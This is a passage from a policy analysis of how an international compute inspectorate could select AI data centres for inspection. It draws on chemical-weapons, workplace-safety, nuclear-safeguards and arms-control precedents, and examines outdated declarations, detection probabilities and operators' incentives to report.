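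Accurate forms can also mislead inspectors. In the Center for Progressive Reform's *Updating OSHA Inspection Policies*, a researcher at the University of Pennsylvania argues that choosing sites by injury rate alone sends inspectors to many "sheep in wolves' clothing", firms that comply fully despite a high injury rate. It also misses firms whose rates are low because they report inaccurately, or because a serious danger has not yet hurt anyone. The researcher's team planned to combine the results of all OSHA inspections in 2008 and 2009 with several dozen other facts about each workplace, such as signs of financial trouble, to see which predicted violations.

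#### A test of OSHA's choices

Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, measured how much OSHA's choices mattered. OSHA had allocated some of the programme's inspections at random among workplaces on its target list, so the inspected and uninspected workplaces were alike on average. The difference in their later injuries shows the effect of the inspection.

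Each inspection led to 2.4 fewer serious injuries over the next five years, a reduction of 9 percent. That implies about 27 serious injuries per workplace over the same period without an inspection, so the programme was reaching workplaces where serious injuries were common. It could have done much better, though. The researchers used machine learning to predict injuries at each workplace and the number an inspection would prevent, then simulated other ways of choosing sites.

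OSHA could have averted up to twice as many injuries if it had sent inspectors where they would prevent the most. It would have done nearly as well by sending them where it expected the most injuries. The second method is simpler because an agency can predict injuries from past records without estimating how each employer will respond to a visit.

The simulations assume that employers' own injury figures are good enough to use and that results from the randomised workplaces apply to others. Both assumptions are open to doubt, and Johnson and colleagues examine them in their online appendix. It is harder to tell how employers would behave once they knew the new method, because the simulations use records from employers who were responding to OSHA's old rule. Some might report differently if an algorithm began to choose the sites. In *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning*, Johnson,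 Levine and Toffel (2024) nevertheless urge OSHA to adopt the technique.

A compute inspectorate could allocate visits at random from its first year, but it would find it harder to measure their effect. Injuries happen with or without inspections, and most employers eventually record them, so researchers can estimate how many inspections prevented. There are no comparable records of secret training runs. An inspectorate could use random visits to learn how often declarations are wrong, but it might never learn how many violations the visits deterred.

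### Nuclear material

The IAEA applies safeguards, which are checks that nuclear material stays in peaceful use, at roughly 1,300 facilities and other locations. It makes about 3,000 inspections and other visits a year. It visits the most sensitive sites many times and does not have to select them at random, as the OPCW does with its "other" chemical plants.

Inspection planning starts with accounts of nuclear material. Each facility consists of one or more areas, and the operator records all nuclear material that enters or leaves each area. The state must report inventory changes to the IAEA within 30 days of the end of the month in which they happened. Operators also stop, usually about once a year, to measure all the nuclear material they hold.

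If a plant starts with 500 kilograms of uranium, receives 200 and ships 180, its books should show 520. If the operator measures only 517, three kilograms are unaccounted for. Some of that may be measurement error or material stuck in pipes, so inspectors make their own measurements and judge whether the gap is too large to come from these causes alone. They also compare the shipper's figures with the receiver's.

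The IAEA decides how often to check nuclear material by how quickly a state could turn it into part of a bomb. If a bomb's worth of separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium goes missing, the IAEA aims to detect the loss within a month. The goal is three months for plutonium in spent reactor fuel, because the state would first have to extract it, and a year for low-enriched uranium, which would need further enrichment. The IAEA can relax these intervals in countries where it has found no sign of undeclared material or activities.

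#### Random visits and daily declarations

The IAEA's standard safeguards agreement, which dates from the early 1970s, lets it make some routine inspections without notice and choose them at random. In many countries it now replaces part of the fixed schedule with random visits at short notice. Fewer visits can then have a similar deterrent effect, because the operator has to be ready for one on any day.

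A surprise visit has limited use if the latest declaration is a month old, since the operator can explain any difference as a recent change. At some plants that make reactor fuel, the IAEA avoids this problem with an electronic "mailbox". The operator enters its current stock and movements every day or so and cannot alter an entry afterwards. The operator also keeps items in place for an agreed time, so that material cannot arrive and leave before inspectors can see it. When inspectors arrive, they compare what they find with the latest entry.

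Headquarters does not have to analyse the mailbox entries constantly. Most may go unread, but the operator has to write each one without knowing which day inspectors will check. Frequent declarations therefore take the inspectorate much less work than frequent inspections.

#### Looking beyond the accounts

The IAEA learned in Iraq that inspections based on accounts of declared nuclear material can miss a secret programme. Before 1991, its inspectors regularly checked the declared material at the Tuwaitha research centre while Iraq ran a secret programme to enrich uranium, partly in other buildings at the same centre. The inspectors used the accounts to decide what to check, so they went to material that Iraq was willing to show them. They had little reason, and in practice little freedom, to look elsewhere.

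The member states responded in 1997 with a model for additional agreements, which many countries have since adopted. These countries also declare activities such as uranium mining, the manufacture of enrichment equipment and the use of each building at a nuclear site, with most updates due every 15 May. The IAEA can ask to visit with 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours if its inspectors are already at the site. The agreement bars the IAEA from checking all this information mechanically or systematically, so staff have to decide which questions are worth a visit.

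Nuclear inspectorates choose sites country by country. Analysts work out how a state could obtain material for a bomb, given its facilities and skills, and where inspectors would be most likely to notice each route. They compare the state's declarations with satellite images, trade data, scientific papers, earlier inspection results and information from other governments. They then draw up a yearly plan for each state, which staff can change when new information turns up.

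This lets the IAEA act on information that no declaration contains. The OPCW chooses chemical plants with a formula that cannot take such information into account, but a state can examine the formula and see that it applies equally to everyone. Russia objected in the early 2010s that the IAEA's approach could become subjective and depend on intelligence from rival governments. The United States and China might well raise the same objection to a compute inspectorate, each fearing that the other would influence the choice of sites.

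The IAEA keeps its detailed results confidential, so outsiders cannot calculate how often a faulty declaration wastes a visit. Of these inspectorates, only the OPCW has a published rate that a compute inspectorate could use as a rough benchmark.

### From plants and reactors to data centres

Sites on a compute registry would differ from all of these in number, how fast they change and how easily their contents can be moved.

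| | "Other" chemical plants | Workplaces in OSHA's programme | Nuclear facilities | AI data centres |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Number | 4,441 inspectable | Many thousands | About 1,300 | A few hundred large sites at most; small clusters unknown |
| Basis for choice | Weighted lottery | Injury reports and random samples | Accounts, random visits and analysis of each state | Not settled |
| Age of data at the visit | One to two years | One to three years | Days to a few months | Up to about 90 days under the draft agreement |
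| What could disappear | Chemicals, but not the plant | Little | Material, but not the reactor | Chips, servers and the training run |

#### Number of sites

Large data centres are few enough to visit regularly. Epoch AI's database lists 96 sites, so an inspectorate that could make 200 visits a year, as the OPCW does to industrial sites, could visit each one twice. Only the dates of the visits would then be left to chance. Checking training records might take longer than inspecting a chemical plant, but the number of sites would not be the main obstacle.

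Small clusters are more like the "other" chemical plants. In the draft agreement's invented country, a thousand clusters have only 30 chips each. If inspectors visited 3 percent of them a year, each owner would face almost no risk of inspection. A two-tier system, with frequent visits to large sites and visits to randomly chosen small ones, would follow the OPCW's practice of inspecting Schedule 1 plants far more often than the rest.

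The OPCW's geographical weights would work badly for AI. Most of the chips are in a few countries, especially the United States, so spreading visits evenly among governments would send many inspections to places with little computing power. A limit of 20 visits per country would be even more harmful. Negotiators should expect pressure for similar rules, because governments accept inspections more readily when their neighbours are inspected too.

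#### Speed of change

Old data retains some value for chemical plants and dangerous workplaces because they change slowly, but data centres often change too quickly for that. On the OPCW's timetable, Brackwater Hosting would have until March 2027 to declare the state of Quarry Road at the end of 2026. Staff would select sites that November, and an inspector might arrive in the summer of 2028. By then, the declared tenant could have left, and another company could have started and finished several sixty-day training runs.

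A compute inspectorate would do better to copy the IAEA and base the frequency of its checks on how long a violation takes. To have a good chance of finding a sixty-day run in progress, it would have to visit or check remotely at least every two months, although records kept on the chips could allow longer gaps.

The mailbox also looks well suited to data centres. Brackwater could enter the serial numbers in its hall, the current tenant and the workload every evening, so the planned move in June would not cause a false alarm. Producing this list by computer is easier than weighing uranium at a fuel plant, but the inspector would still have to check that the list was accurate.

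#### Ease of moving the object

Reactors and chemical works don't move, so even a very old address usually leads inspectors to the right place, but smaller objects can be gone before inspectors arrive. The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) describes a case in Syria, where experts from the former government's programme told the OPCW in August 2025 about 75 undeclared cylinders at a military base near Aleppo that might have counted as chemical weapons.

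The OPCW and the new Syrian authorities postponed the visit because they could not guarantee the team's safety. The OPCW advised the authorities to keep the items where they were. When inspectors reached the base on 27 January 2026, the cylinders were gone. The next day, Syrian officials said that someone had removed them on 24 December and that a local scrapyard had reportedly destroyed them. Inspectors found parts at the scrapyard that may have come from the cylinders, and the authorities opened an investigation.

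Servers full of AI chips are at least as easy to remove as scrap, and unlike scrap they keep their value and can be used elsewhere. The 4,000 chips that Quarry Road plans to move fill 500 servers, which would fit in a small convoy of trucks. For an "other" chemical plant, the treaty gives the state at least 120 hours' notice of an inspection. An operator couldn't move a factory in those five days, but could empty much of a data hall and refill it after the inspectors left.

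## What goes wrong when a declaration is out of date?

A site visit reveals only some of the changes that make a declaration outdated. Inspectors who arrive at an empty building know at once that the visit has failed. But if only the tenant or the workload has changed, they may find every chip in place and leave satisfied, without learning what the chips are now used for.

| What changed | What the inspector finds | What the inspector could miss |
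| --- | --- | --- |
| The site has not opened yet, or has closed | A building site or an empty hall | Violations at a working site that could have had the visit |
| The chips moved | Gaps in the racks, or other chips | Whatever the chips are doing at their new address |
| The owner or tenant changed | The declared chips, all in place | The new tenant's work |
| The use changed | The declared chips and tenant | A forbidden training run, especially one that has ended |

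### Sites with nothing to inspect

Many data centres first enter official records when a company applies to build them. In Malaysia, the trade minister said on 4 November 2026 that the government had approved 117 data centres and that 55 were operating, according to The Straits Times' *Strict environmental conditions imposed on data centres, says Malaysian PM Anwar*. The other 62 were planned or under construction. The Vanguard USA (2026) reports the same figures, citing the national news agency, Bernama. If inspectors picked 20 sites at random from the list of approvals, on average ten or eleven would have no working data centre.

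Other counts of Malaysian data centres are quite different. *27 Data Centre Projects Worth RM225.97 Billion Approved In Malaysia* (2026) reports that a government task force had approved 27 projects by July and that one was running. The research firm BMI counted 125 data centres in operation and 26 under construction, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *马国去年至今批准建设27个数据中心*. The task force has existed only since February 2025, which probably explains its low figure. Inspectors would need a registry that specifies which projects it covers and defines "operating", since a hall may have power for months before it has chips.

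An approved project can be on the list long before there is anything to inspect. Malaysia's trade ministry says data-centre projects typically take 12 to 24 months, according to The Sun's *Govt has approved 21 data centre projects worth RM113.8b*. The property consultancy JLL estimates that 57 percent of projects worldwide were delayed by at least three months in 2025, according to Khaleej Times' *Malaysia's resource anxiety tests Asia's fastest data centre build-out* (2026).

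Inspectors who travel to a site that is still being built lose a few days. An open site that is still listed as unfinished is probably a worse problem, because inspectors have no reason to visit it. Malaysia's investment authority checks on the task force's projects through reports every six months. If a hall the size of Quarry Road opened the day after one of these reports, its tenant could complete three sixty-day training runs before the next report.

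#### The Texas queue

Texas has a long list of data centres that may never be built. Companies that want to connect a large site to the main Texas grid apply to its operator, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT). Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of the data centres in this queue on 3 August 2026, according to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026). At the time, the requests totalled more than 474 gigawatts, over five times the grid's record peak demand, and about 90 percent of them were for data centres.

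The queue held more than 1,800 projects. WTOP News' *Data center approvals in Texas halted until audits completed* (2026) reports that the Texas Tribune had identified at least 335 data centres operating in the state and 248 planned. It adds that neither the state nor the federal government has a database of them. The newspaper's list is therefore much closer to what an inspector needs than the official queue, though more than two-fifths of its sites are only planned.

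The Texas audit covers up to 300 projects, according to *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data center proposals* (Cobler, 2026). It concerns the grid, water, public subsidies and ownership rather than AI chips. In September, ERCOT provisionally put 204 projects in its top tier and 158 in a second tier for further study, and excluded 373 from its first group study, according to The National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*. The chairman of the state's utility commission had said in June that "a lot of that load will not actually come here." ERCOT's reports on the audit are due by 10 December.

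ERCOT's *Long-Term Load Forecast Update (2025-2031) and Methodology Changes* (Vegas, Rickerson and Scheel, 2025) also compares requests with outcomes for large electricity users that were due to start between 2022 and 2024. These users started about 220 days late on average, and the data centres among them drew only 49.8 percent of the power requested. An inspector who trusted the declared start date would therefore often arrive about seven months early. One who came after the opening might find half the expected load, and would have to work out whether the operator had hidden chips elsewhere or had never installed them.

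ERCOT's *Large Load Interconnection Status Update* (2026) deals with part of this problem by separating sites with permission to switch on from sites that ERCOT has observed running. LLI Radar's unofficial tally, *ERCOT · Large-load interconnection · the public record*, lists 9,042 megawatts at sites with permission in March 2026, but only 3,883 megawatts that ERCOT had observed in operation. An inspectorate could sample the running sites and occasionally visit the others to confirm that they are still idle.

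ERCOT measures a running site by the highest consumption it has ever recorded there. This helps engineers plan for the peak, but a hall that has since closed could keep its old figure, so inspectors also need the latest reading.

### Chips that have moved

Chips can also leave a site that stays open. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that some companies had rented space in local data centres, imported GPUs and later re-exported them, according to The Vanguard USA. A register of imports would still list these chips as being in Malaysia. An inspector who went to the rented space would find empty racks or another customer's servers, and would have no right to follow the chips into the next country.

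An out-of-date declaration can also make an honest move look like a violation at both sites. After the planned June move, 4,000 declared chips would be missing from Quarry Road, and site 0522 would have 4,000 undeclared ones. Somebody would have to match the serial numbers to show that they were the same chips.

Inspectors may not be able to tell from the electricity meter whether chips have moved. Tom's Hardware, cited by The Vanguard USA, argues that power data could help authorities notice discrepancies between GPU imports and operations, but that nobody can work out the number of chips from consumption alone. If Quarry Road's electricity use fell by a quarter, that would be consistent with the move, but also with 16,000 chips that were idle for part of the day.

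### New owners and tenants

A sale or a new lease can leave the hall physically unchanged. The serial numbers and power still match the declaration, so the inspector can't see that the tenant is different. The inspector arrives with questions for Pinder Labs, the declared tenant, which may have left in May. Brackwater's staff can say who replaced it only if they know and their contract allows them to tell. The new tenant's training records will be in its own files, possibly in another country.

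A change in a tenant's ownership can matter even if the tenant stays. The US remote-access rule depends partly on where a tenant's parent company has its headquarters. If a Chinese company bought Pinder Labs, the rule could begin to restrict the supply of chips for Pinder Labs to use at a hall outside the United States, even if no chips had moved and the tenant's name was the same.

In its audit, Texas asks each project who owns and controls it, so the state evidently did not have this information for all of them. Ownership may also change before a site opens. The National Law Review describes a standard grid contract that the utility commission's staff proposed in November. The staff asked for comments on whether to forbid companies from assigning the contract to someone else. A ban would keep the names in the file accurate for longer, though the company that signed could still come under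 a new parent company.

### New uses

A change of use is the hardest change to see, because an operator can make it with software in minutes while keeping the same chips and tenant. A hall that ran finished models for customers on Monday can be training a new one on Tuesday. If an inspector comes during the training run and checks only hardware, the hall passes. Afterwards, evidence may survive in saved copies of the model and other records, but an inspector who believes that the hall has only ever run finished models may not ask for them.

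Some changes of use are slower and more visible. In 2024 Core Scientific, a Bitcoin-mining company, agreed to convert part of its capacity, including a site in Denton, Texas, into data halls for CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips. Bitcoin mining uses different chips from AI, so the conversion involved new equipment and building work. A list that still described the site as a mine would have had the right address, and perhaps roughly the right power, but would have given an AI inspector no reason to visit.

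### What outdated entries do to the odds

The effect on detection depends on whose entries are outdated. In the invented example of 200 sites, 10 violators and 20 random visits, the detection probability is 66 percent when the list is current. Suppose a quarter of the entries are outdated, equally often for violators and for everyone else, and a visit based on an outdated entry finds nothing. Only about 15 of the 20 visits are useful, and the detection probability falls to about 55 percent. Inspectors would need seven more visits to bring it back to 66 percent.

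More visits help much less if the violators are the ones with outdated entries.

| Outdated entries | Detection probability with 20 visits | With 40 visits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 66% | 90% |
| A quarter of all entries, at random | 55% | 81% |
| Those of eight violators | 19% | 36% |
| Those of all ten violators | 0% | 0% |

In the case in the last row, inspectors could visit every listed address and catch nobody, which would make them more confident that everyone was complying.

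Even if nobody lies, outdated entries can be concentrated at the sites where violations are most likely. Entries go out of date fastest at sites where chips arrive every week and tenants and jobs change often, and a company that wants to start a large new training run needs a site like that. A half-empty hall with one long-standing customer will have an accurate entry, and its operator probably has little to hide. If violators also filed late on purpose, violations and outdated entries would coincide even more often.

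Entries for unopened sites do harm in a different way, by wasting visits. Suppose 50 of the 200 entries are for sites still under construction, and all ten violators are among the 150 working sites. The detection probability is still 66 percent, because each violator has the same chance of a visit as before. But if the inspectorate removed those 50 entries first, the same 20 visits would give it a 77 percent chance. Removing them takes little effort, since a satellite image or a call to the electricity company will usually show whether a hall exists.

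Outdated entries also produce false alarms. On average, one visit in 20 reaches one of the ten violators. If a quarter of the other 19 sites have entries that are outdated in a way an inspection would reveal, such as listing chips that are no longer there, inspectors will find about five innocent discrepancies for each real violation and have to investigate all six. After a few such rounds, they might begin to accept the explanation that the chips were moved last month, which a violator could also give.

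### How much training fits between two updates

A registry's update interval is too long if a violator can start and finish a forbidden training run between updates. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* gives figures for a rough test. Sixteen H100s working in 8-bit arithmetic at half their peak rate would take 7.3 days to perform 10²² FLOP and two years to perform 10²⁴ FLOP, the threshold at which the draft agreement bans training. One H100 would take about 11,700 days, or 32 years, to reach that threshold.

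Dividing 11,700 by the length of an interval gives the smallest cluster that could finish the run in that time. The cluster sizes below come from this division and are not in the draft agreement.

| Size of the run | H100s needed to finish in 14 days | In 90 days | In a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10²⁴ FLOP, the draft agreement's limit | 835 | 130 | 32 |
| 10²⁵ FLOP, the EU's threshold | 8,400 | 1,300 | 320 |
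| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the size of Grok 4's run | 420,000 | 65,000 | 16,000 |

The draft agreement requires a new register every 90 days, which is long enough for 130 H100s, or just 17 servers, to complete a forbidden run. It also requires 14 days' notice before chips move. An operator could give notice on time, use 835 of the chips to complete a forbidden run during those 14 days, and then ship them with inspectors present.

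These are best cases for the violator. If the chips ran at 30 percent of peak, as at Quarry Road, a 90-day run would need about 220 of them rather than 130. The violator also has to fit the run between two filings. If filings were 90 days apart and the run began on a random date, a 60-day run would have a one in three chance of fitting, and a two-week run an 84 percent chance. But an operator who knows the filing dates can start the run the day after a filing.

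Faster updates would not solve this problem for large sites. At the pace of its declared run, the Quarry Road hall would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 29 hours. Abilene had 510,000 H100-equivalents in May and could in principle have matched the compute used in Grok 4's training run in less than twelve days. A registry would need new entries several times a day to keep up with what such sites can do, and somebody would still have to check them.

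#### Why continuous monitoring helps

Scher and colleagues would use monitoring, rather than the register, to learn what declared chips are doing. Under their draft, inspectors could be at the site, tamper-proof cameras could watch the hall, and instruments could measure its power, heat and network traffic. Operators would declare their workloads, and the monitoring body could have some of them rerun to check whether the results matched. If a tenant or workload changed the day after a filing, the monitors could notice within hours or days.

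Monitors then need the register only to find the right building in the first place. After that, they can see for themselves when servers leave. Scher and colleagues cite a precedent in the 1987 treaty that banned US and Soviet intermediate-range missiles. The treaty allowed inspectors to watch the exits of certain missile factories continuously, and to weigh and sometimes X-ray any vehicle big enough to carry a missile. This would be harder at a data centre, because a server fits in an ordinary van.

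The IAEA already uses more than 1,400 cameras and 400 radiation and other sensors around the world, according to a passage that Scher and colleagues quote. Cameras are much less informative about chips than about fuel rods, because a rack looks the same whatever it is computing. The draft therefore depends on methods for distinguishing training from inference, which still need research. Monitors at declared sites also cannot detect chips kept elsewhere. To find those, the draft relies on intelligence gathering and challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits prompted by a specific suspicion.

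No law now in force provides for continuous monitoring of AI chips. Inspectors who had only an annual list, such as the EU's energy database, would be in the situation shown in the last column of the table. In the year between two reports, a hall the size of Quarry Road could train a model as large as Grok 4.

### Notices of change

The simplest remedy is to make operators report changes as they happen. The United States and Russia did this under New START, the 2010 treaty that limited their long-range nuclear weapons. They exchanged full lists of these weapons every six months, and in between they notified each other when an item moved or changed status, generally within five days. They gave advance notice of some events, including 48 hours' warning before a new solid-fuelled missile left the factory. Each missile and bomber had its own identification number, so the recipient could update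 a single line of the list.

The two countries had sent more than 25,000 notifications by early 2023, or roughly 2,000 a year. Treaty staff could manage that many, but each side had only hundreds of deployed missiles and bombers, and Quarry Road alone has 16,000 chips. A compute registry would need operators' inventory software to send the notices, and it would have to accept one notice for a whole truckload of chips.

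New START also showed how such a list fails. On-site inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic, but notifications continued for almost three years, so both sides had a current list that nobody was checking on the ground. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, and each government stopped sending most of its notifications that year, so the last full lists began to go out of date. Inspections had not resumed when the treaty expired in February 2026.

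Notices of change work best for moves and sales. They are little use for tracking changes of use at a site where computing jobs start every hour, unless the rule exempts jobs below a set size.

### Entries that expire

A registry can also give each field an expiry date. Brackwater might have to reconfirm its address every year, its tenant every month and its workload every week. If it missed a deadline, the registry would mark that field "unconfirmed", and an inspector would at least know not to rely on it.

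Texas has a version of this rule. According to ERCOT's *Batch Zero Conditional Classification issued to Transmission and/or Distribution Service Providers* (2026), the grid companies had submitted some projects as already running, but ERCOT provisionally decided that they did not qualify. It planned to give those projects fourteen business days to submit new evidence. Any that failed to do so would have to wait for a later study before they could connect.

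Removing expired entries works for ERCOT because companies want to stay on its list. A violator would want to drop off an inspectorate's list, so the inspectorate should keep expired entries and be more likely to visit those sites, much as the US workplace-safety agency selects some of its inspections from employers that sent no report.

For planning, an inspectorate could correct old entries by the average error. Vegas and colleagues describe how ERCOT began to do this in 2025. It assumed that every large new user would start 180 days late and that new data centres would draw 49.8 percent of the power requested. It cut the figure further for projects backed only by a letter from a grid company's officer. This method gives better totals, but an inspector can't use it to work out which halls are late.

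ERCOT came to prefer checking projects one by one. *Proposal to Adjust 2026 Long-Term Load Forecast* (2026) starts from a preliminary forecast of almost 368 gigawatts of peak demand in 2032, about four times the record peak. It offers two ways to correct the forecast, using either the share of past projects that started as planned or the group study, which tests each project's eligibility. ERCOT recommended the group study, even though its results would take months longer.

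### Asking again before a visit

Inspectors could ask the operator to confirm the entry a day or two before they travel. This would have prevented the false alarm at Quarry Road and would avoid most trips to empty halls. But the operator would then know that inspectors are coming, and two days is enough to stop a training run, delete its files and send some servers away.

The inspectorate can avoid giving that warning by asking every operator to confirm its entries. If all 200 operators have to do so on the same morning and inspectors then visit 20 of them, each operator learns only that it has a 10 percent chance of a visit, which it already knew. The 180 extra confirmations take little work if software produces them. The IAEA applies a similar idea every day through electronic mailboxes at some fuel plants.

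Some companies will not reply in time. FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause* reports that 93 percent of the companies in Texas had replied to ERCOT's request for information by 5 November, three months after the governor's order. The rest had not, even though companies that fail the audit cannot connect to the grid. An inspectorate could treat a missing reply as a reason to visit.

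Inspectors could also ask for current figures when they arrive. At missile bases under New START, the hosts began an inspection by telling the inspectors how many missiles were deployed there and how many warheads each one carried. The inspectors then chose a missile and counted its warheads. By then it was too late for the hosts to change anything, so they had little to gain by giving false figures.

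### A freeze on movements

It was too late because the treaty also barred missiles, launchers and other covered items from leaving the base once inspectors had named it. Inspectors gave at least 32 hours' notice that they were coming to the country, but they named the base only after landing. The hosts then had about an hour to impose the restrictions, which lasted until the inspectors had arrived and completed their first checks.

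A data centre could follow the same sequence. Once Brackwater heard that inspectors had chosen Quarry Road, no server could leave or enter the site. Brackwater would give the inspectors an updated list showing 12,000 chips, along with the transfer papers for the other 4,000, and the inspectors would draw their sample from that list. They should still note whether Brackwater had reported the move on time. If operators could always correct their entries without consequence when inspectors arrived, they would have little reason to keep them up to date.

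The freeze has to cover data as well as hardware, because an operator can stop a job and erase the saved copies of a model in much less than an hour, faster than anyone could remove a missile. Brackwater and its tenant would have to keep all logs and saved models from the moment of the announcement, and inspectors would want a way to detect deletions, such as hashed records that the operator had filed earlier.

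A freeze also delays a lot of computing capacity at fast-growing sites. Abilene was adding more than 4,000 H100-equivalents a day in the spring of 2026, so a two-day freeze would have delayed more than 8,000. Inspectors could let deliveries in if they sealed them at the gate and counted them later.

### Early notice of new sites

Inspectors can't learn about a hall before it opens from any of these measures. For nuclear plants, the IAEA addresses this problem with a rule called modified Code 3.1. Under the original version, from the 1970s, a state had to send the IAEA the design of a new plant at least 180 days before nuclear material arrived. In 1992, after the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear programme, the IAEA's board agreed that states should report a new plant as soon as they decide to build it.

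Iran accepted the modified rule in 2003 and announced in 2007 that it was going back to the old one. The IAEA replied that a state cannot change such an arrangement alone. In September 2009 Iran told the IAEA that it was building a second enrichment plant, at Fordow, near Qom. The US, British and French leaders revealed the plant publicly a few days later. Iran said it had made the decision to build in the second half of 2007. Because no nuclear material had arrived, Iran could claim to be early under the old rule, but it was about two years late under the modified one.

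Iran agreed in the 2015 nuclear deal to apply the modified rule again, but stopped doing so in February 2021. The IAEA still holds that the obligation is in force. Negotiators of a compute registry could avoid at least the legal part of a similar dispute by writing the deadline into the main agreement and stating that no party may suspend it alone.

Early notice would be useful for data centres because they take a year or more to build. Inspectors could see the cables and power feeds while the hall was still empty, and install cameras before the first chips arrived. But the registry would receive many notices for projects that nobody ever builds, as the queue at ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, does, so it would need to keep planned sites on a separate list. It would move each site to the inspection list when the electricity company first supplies it with power, without waiting for the operator's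 next report.

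## Why would operators report late or wrongly, and what changes that?

Some operators file late or wrong declarations without meaning to mislead anybody, because they don't have the information or don't realise that the rule applies to them. Others stay silent because they have worked out that it costs less than reporting. Fines may persuade these operators to report, but they can't make Brackwater Hosting report something that only its tenant knows.

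### Honest reasons for a bad entry

How much an operator knows about its tenants depends on what it sells. A cloud company rents out its own chips and bills customers by the chip-hour. It can convert those hours into the total operations each customer has used (Egan and Heim, 2023, *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*). A colocation company provides only the building, power and cooling, so, as the Malaysian analyst Royce Tan pointed out, it may not know who uses the machines.

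If Brackwater is a colocation company, it can read the electricity meter and count the servers, but it has to ask Tern Leasing for the serial numbers and Pinder Labs for the workload, and either may answer late or refuse. If several companies own chips in one building, two of them might report the same shared servers, or each might assume that the other has reported them.

A cloud company may know how much computing power a customer uses without knowing who the customer is. When Egan and Heim wrote, US cloud companies had no duty to verify customers' identities before renting them advanced chips. Egan and Heim proposed identity checks like those banks carry out, and wanted cloud companies to cooperate to limit evasion. Otherwise, a developer could split a training run among several suppliers and look like an ordinary customer to each.

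Confidentiality clauses make operators reluctant to report what they know. In a Star article republished by The Straits Times, Tan says the first priority should be a secure reporting channel that lets the authorities identify the relevant sites without exposing commercial secrets. Such a channel would reduce the fear of leaks, but operators would probably still want a law that clearly overrides their contracts.

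Rules can also be unclear. In November 2026 the US remote-access rule was already in force, but Malaysia's trade ministry had not issued an official notice about it because the ministry was still seeking clarification from Washington. Egan and Heim recommend a threshold that the government reassesses regularly as training becomes more efficient. This keeps the rule relevant, but operators could apply the wrong threshold after each revision.

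In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) followed 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat that appeared to owe the state a yearly environmental audit. About 28 percent filed none in the first year and 33 percent in the second. The regulator had previously judged some of them exempt. Others had changed their products, disputed that the rule covered them, closed down, or taken the risk of not filing. The regulator had no definitive list of the plants that had to file.

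Small owners may also have nobody to do the paperwork. Under the draft agreement, a start-up with three eight-chip servers would have to report every 90 days, the same as Abilene. A short form and software that reads the serial numbers would probably help such a company more than the threat of a fine.

### The operator's calculation

Economists have studied operators who do know the answer and are deciding whether to give it. In the model of Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, somebody who has broken a rule can admit it and pay a fixed penalty, or stay silent and risk a larger one. Admitting it is worthwhile if

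cost of reporting ≤ chance of being caught × penalty if caught

Suppose Brackwater has moved 4,000 chips without giving notice. If it reports the move, it pays $200,000. If it stays silent, there is a 10 percent chance that a visit exposes the move and it is fined $5 million, so silence costs $500,000 on average and Brackwater does better to report. But suppose the report would also reveal a tenant who wants secrecy and would leave, costing Brackwater another $400,000 in profit. Reporting would then cost $600,000, and Brackwater would do better to stay silent.

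Kaplow and Shavell show that an authority can save effort by setting the penalty for admitting a violation equal to what staying silent would cost on average, here $500,000. Operators then have as much reason to obey the rule as before, but inspectors don't have to examine those who come forward. If 40 of 200 operators admit a violation, examining a tenth of the remaining 160 takes 16 visits, compared with 20 if no one had come forward.

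The economist Arun Malik reached a more qualified result in 1993, using a model in which inspections can be wrong and punishment is costly. According to Heyes (2000), in *Implementing Environmental Regulation*, Malik found that self-reporting lets a regulator inspect firms less often but makes it punish them more often. Self-reporting therefore saves money overall only if the reduction in inspections saves more than the extra punishments cost. A registry that fined every operator for every late update might spend a lot collecting small fines.

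Kaplow and Shavell suggest several reasons why people still misreport. The discount for honesty may be too small, or people may underestimate the risk of being caught. Some may not realise they have anything to report, such as a firm that doesn't know one of its chemicals is on a list of toxic substances. Others know that they are unusually hard to catch. An operator that hides a data hall inside a factory is in this last group, and a penalty based on the average chance of detection will be too low to persuade it to report.

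### When a declaration brings the inspectors

In Kaplow and Shavell's model, the authority can examine anyone, and it is most likely to examine those who report no violation. Suppose the largest possible fine is $5 million and the penalty for admitting the worst violation is $500,000. The authority would examine 10 percent of those who report no violation, about 5 percent of those who admit a lesser violation and pay $250,000, and nobody who admits the worst. An operator who had committed the worst violation would then gain nothing by admitting only a lesser one.

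Using a registry to choose inspection sites can discourage operators from declaring. If inspectors visit only declared sites, an operator that declares its site risks an inspection, while one that stays silent has no chance of being caught. Even an enormous fine for failing to declare would then make no difference.

A fine encourages operators to declare their sites only if inspectors can find some undeclared ones. Suppose an operator plans a forbidden training run that carries a $10 million fine. If it declares the site, it faces a 10 percent chance of a visit, and so an expected fine of $1 million, plus $100,000 for filing and hosting inspectors. If inspectors find only 2 percent of undeclared sites, the total penalty at such a site would have to exceed $55 million to make declaring cheaper. If they find 20 percent, the $10 million fine is enough.

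More visits to declared sites can make this problem worse. If the inspectorate doubled a declared site's chance of a visit to 20 percent but still found only 2 percent of undeclared sites, the penalty needed would rise from $55 million to $105 million. An inspectorate should therefore spend part of any extra budget looking for sites missing from its list.

Governments can also make registration valuable. If chipmakers could sell only to registered sites, an operator that wanted new chips would have to declare its hall. This incentive would be much weaker for an operator that already has enough chips or can buy smuggled ones.

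### Visits to operators that did not declare

The US workplace-safety agency already picks some of its inspection sites from employers that sent no report. A compute inspectorate could do the same if it had another list of likely sites, such as one from electricity companies. This method would miss any operator that appears on no list. It would also send inspectors to many owners who don't have to file, so the inspectorate should probably send a letter before visiting.

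Severe penalties are a poor substitute for such follow-up. In Gujarat, roughly three in ten plants failed to file their audits, even though they risked closure and the loss of their water and electricity.

### Leniency for operators that correct their entries

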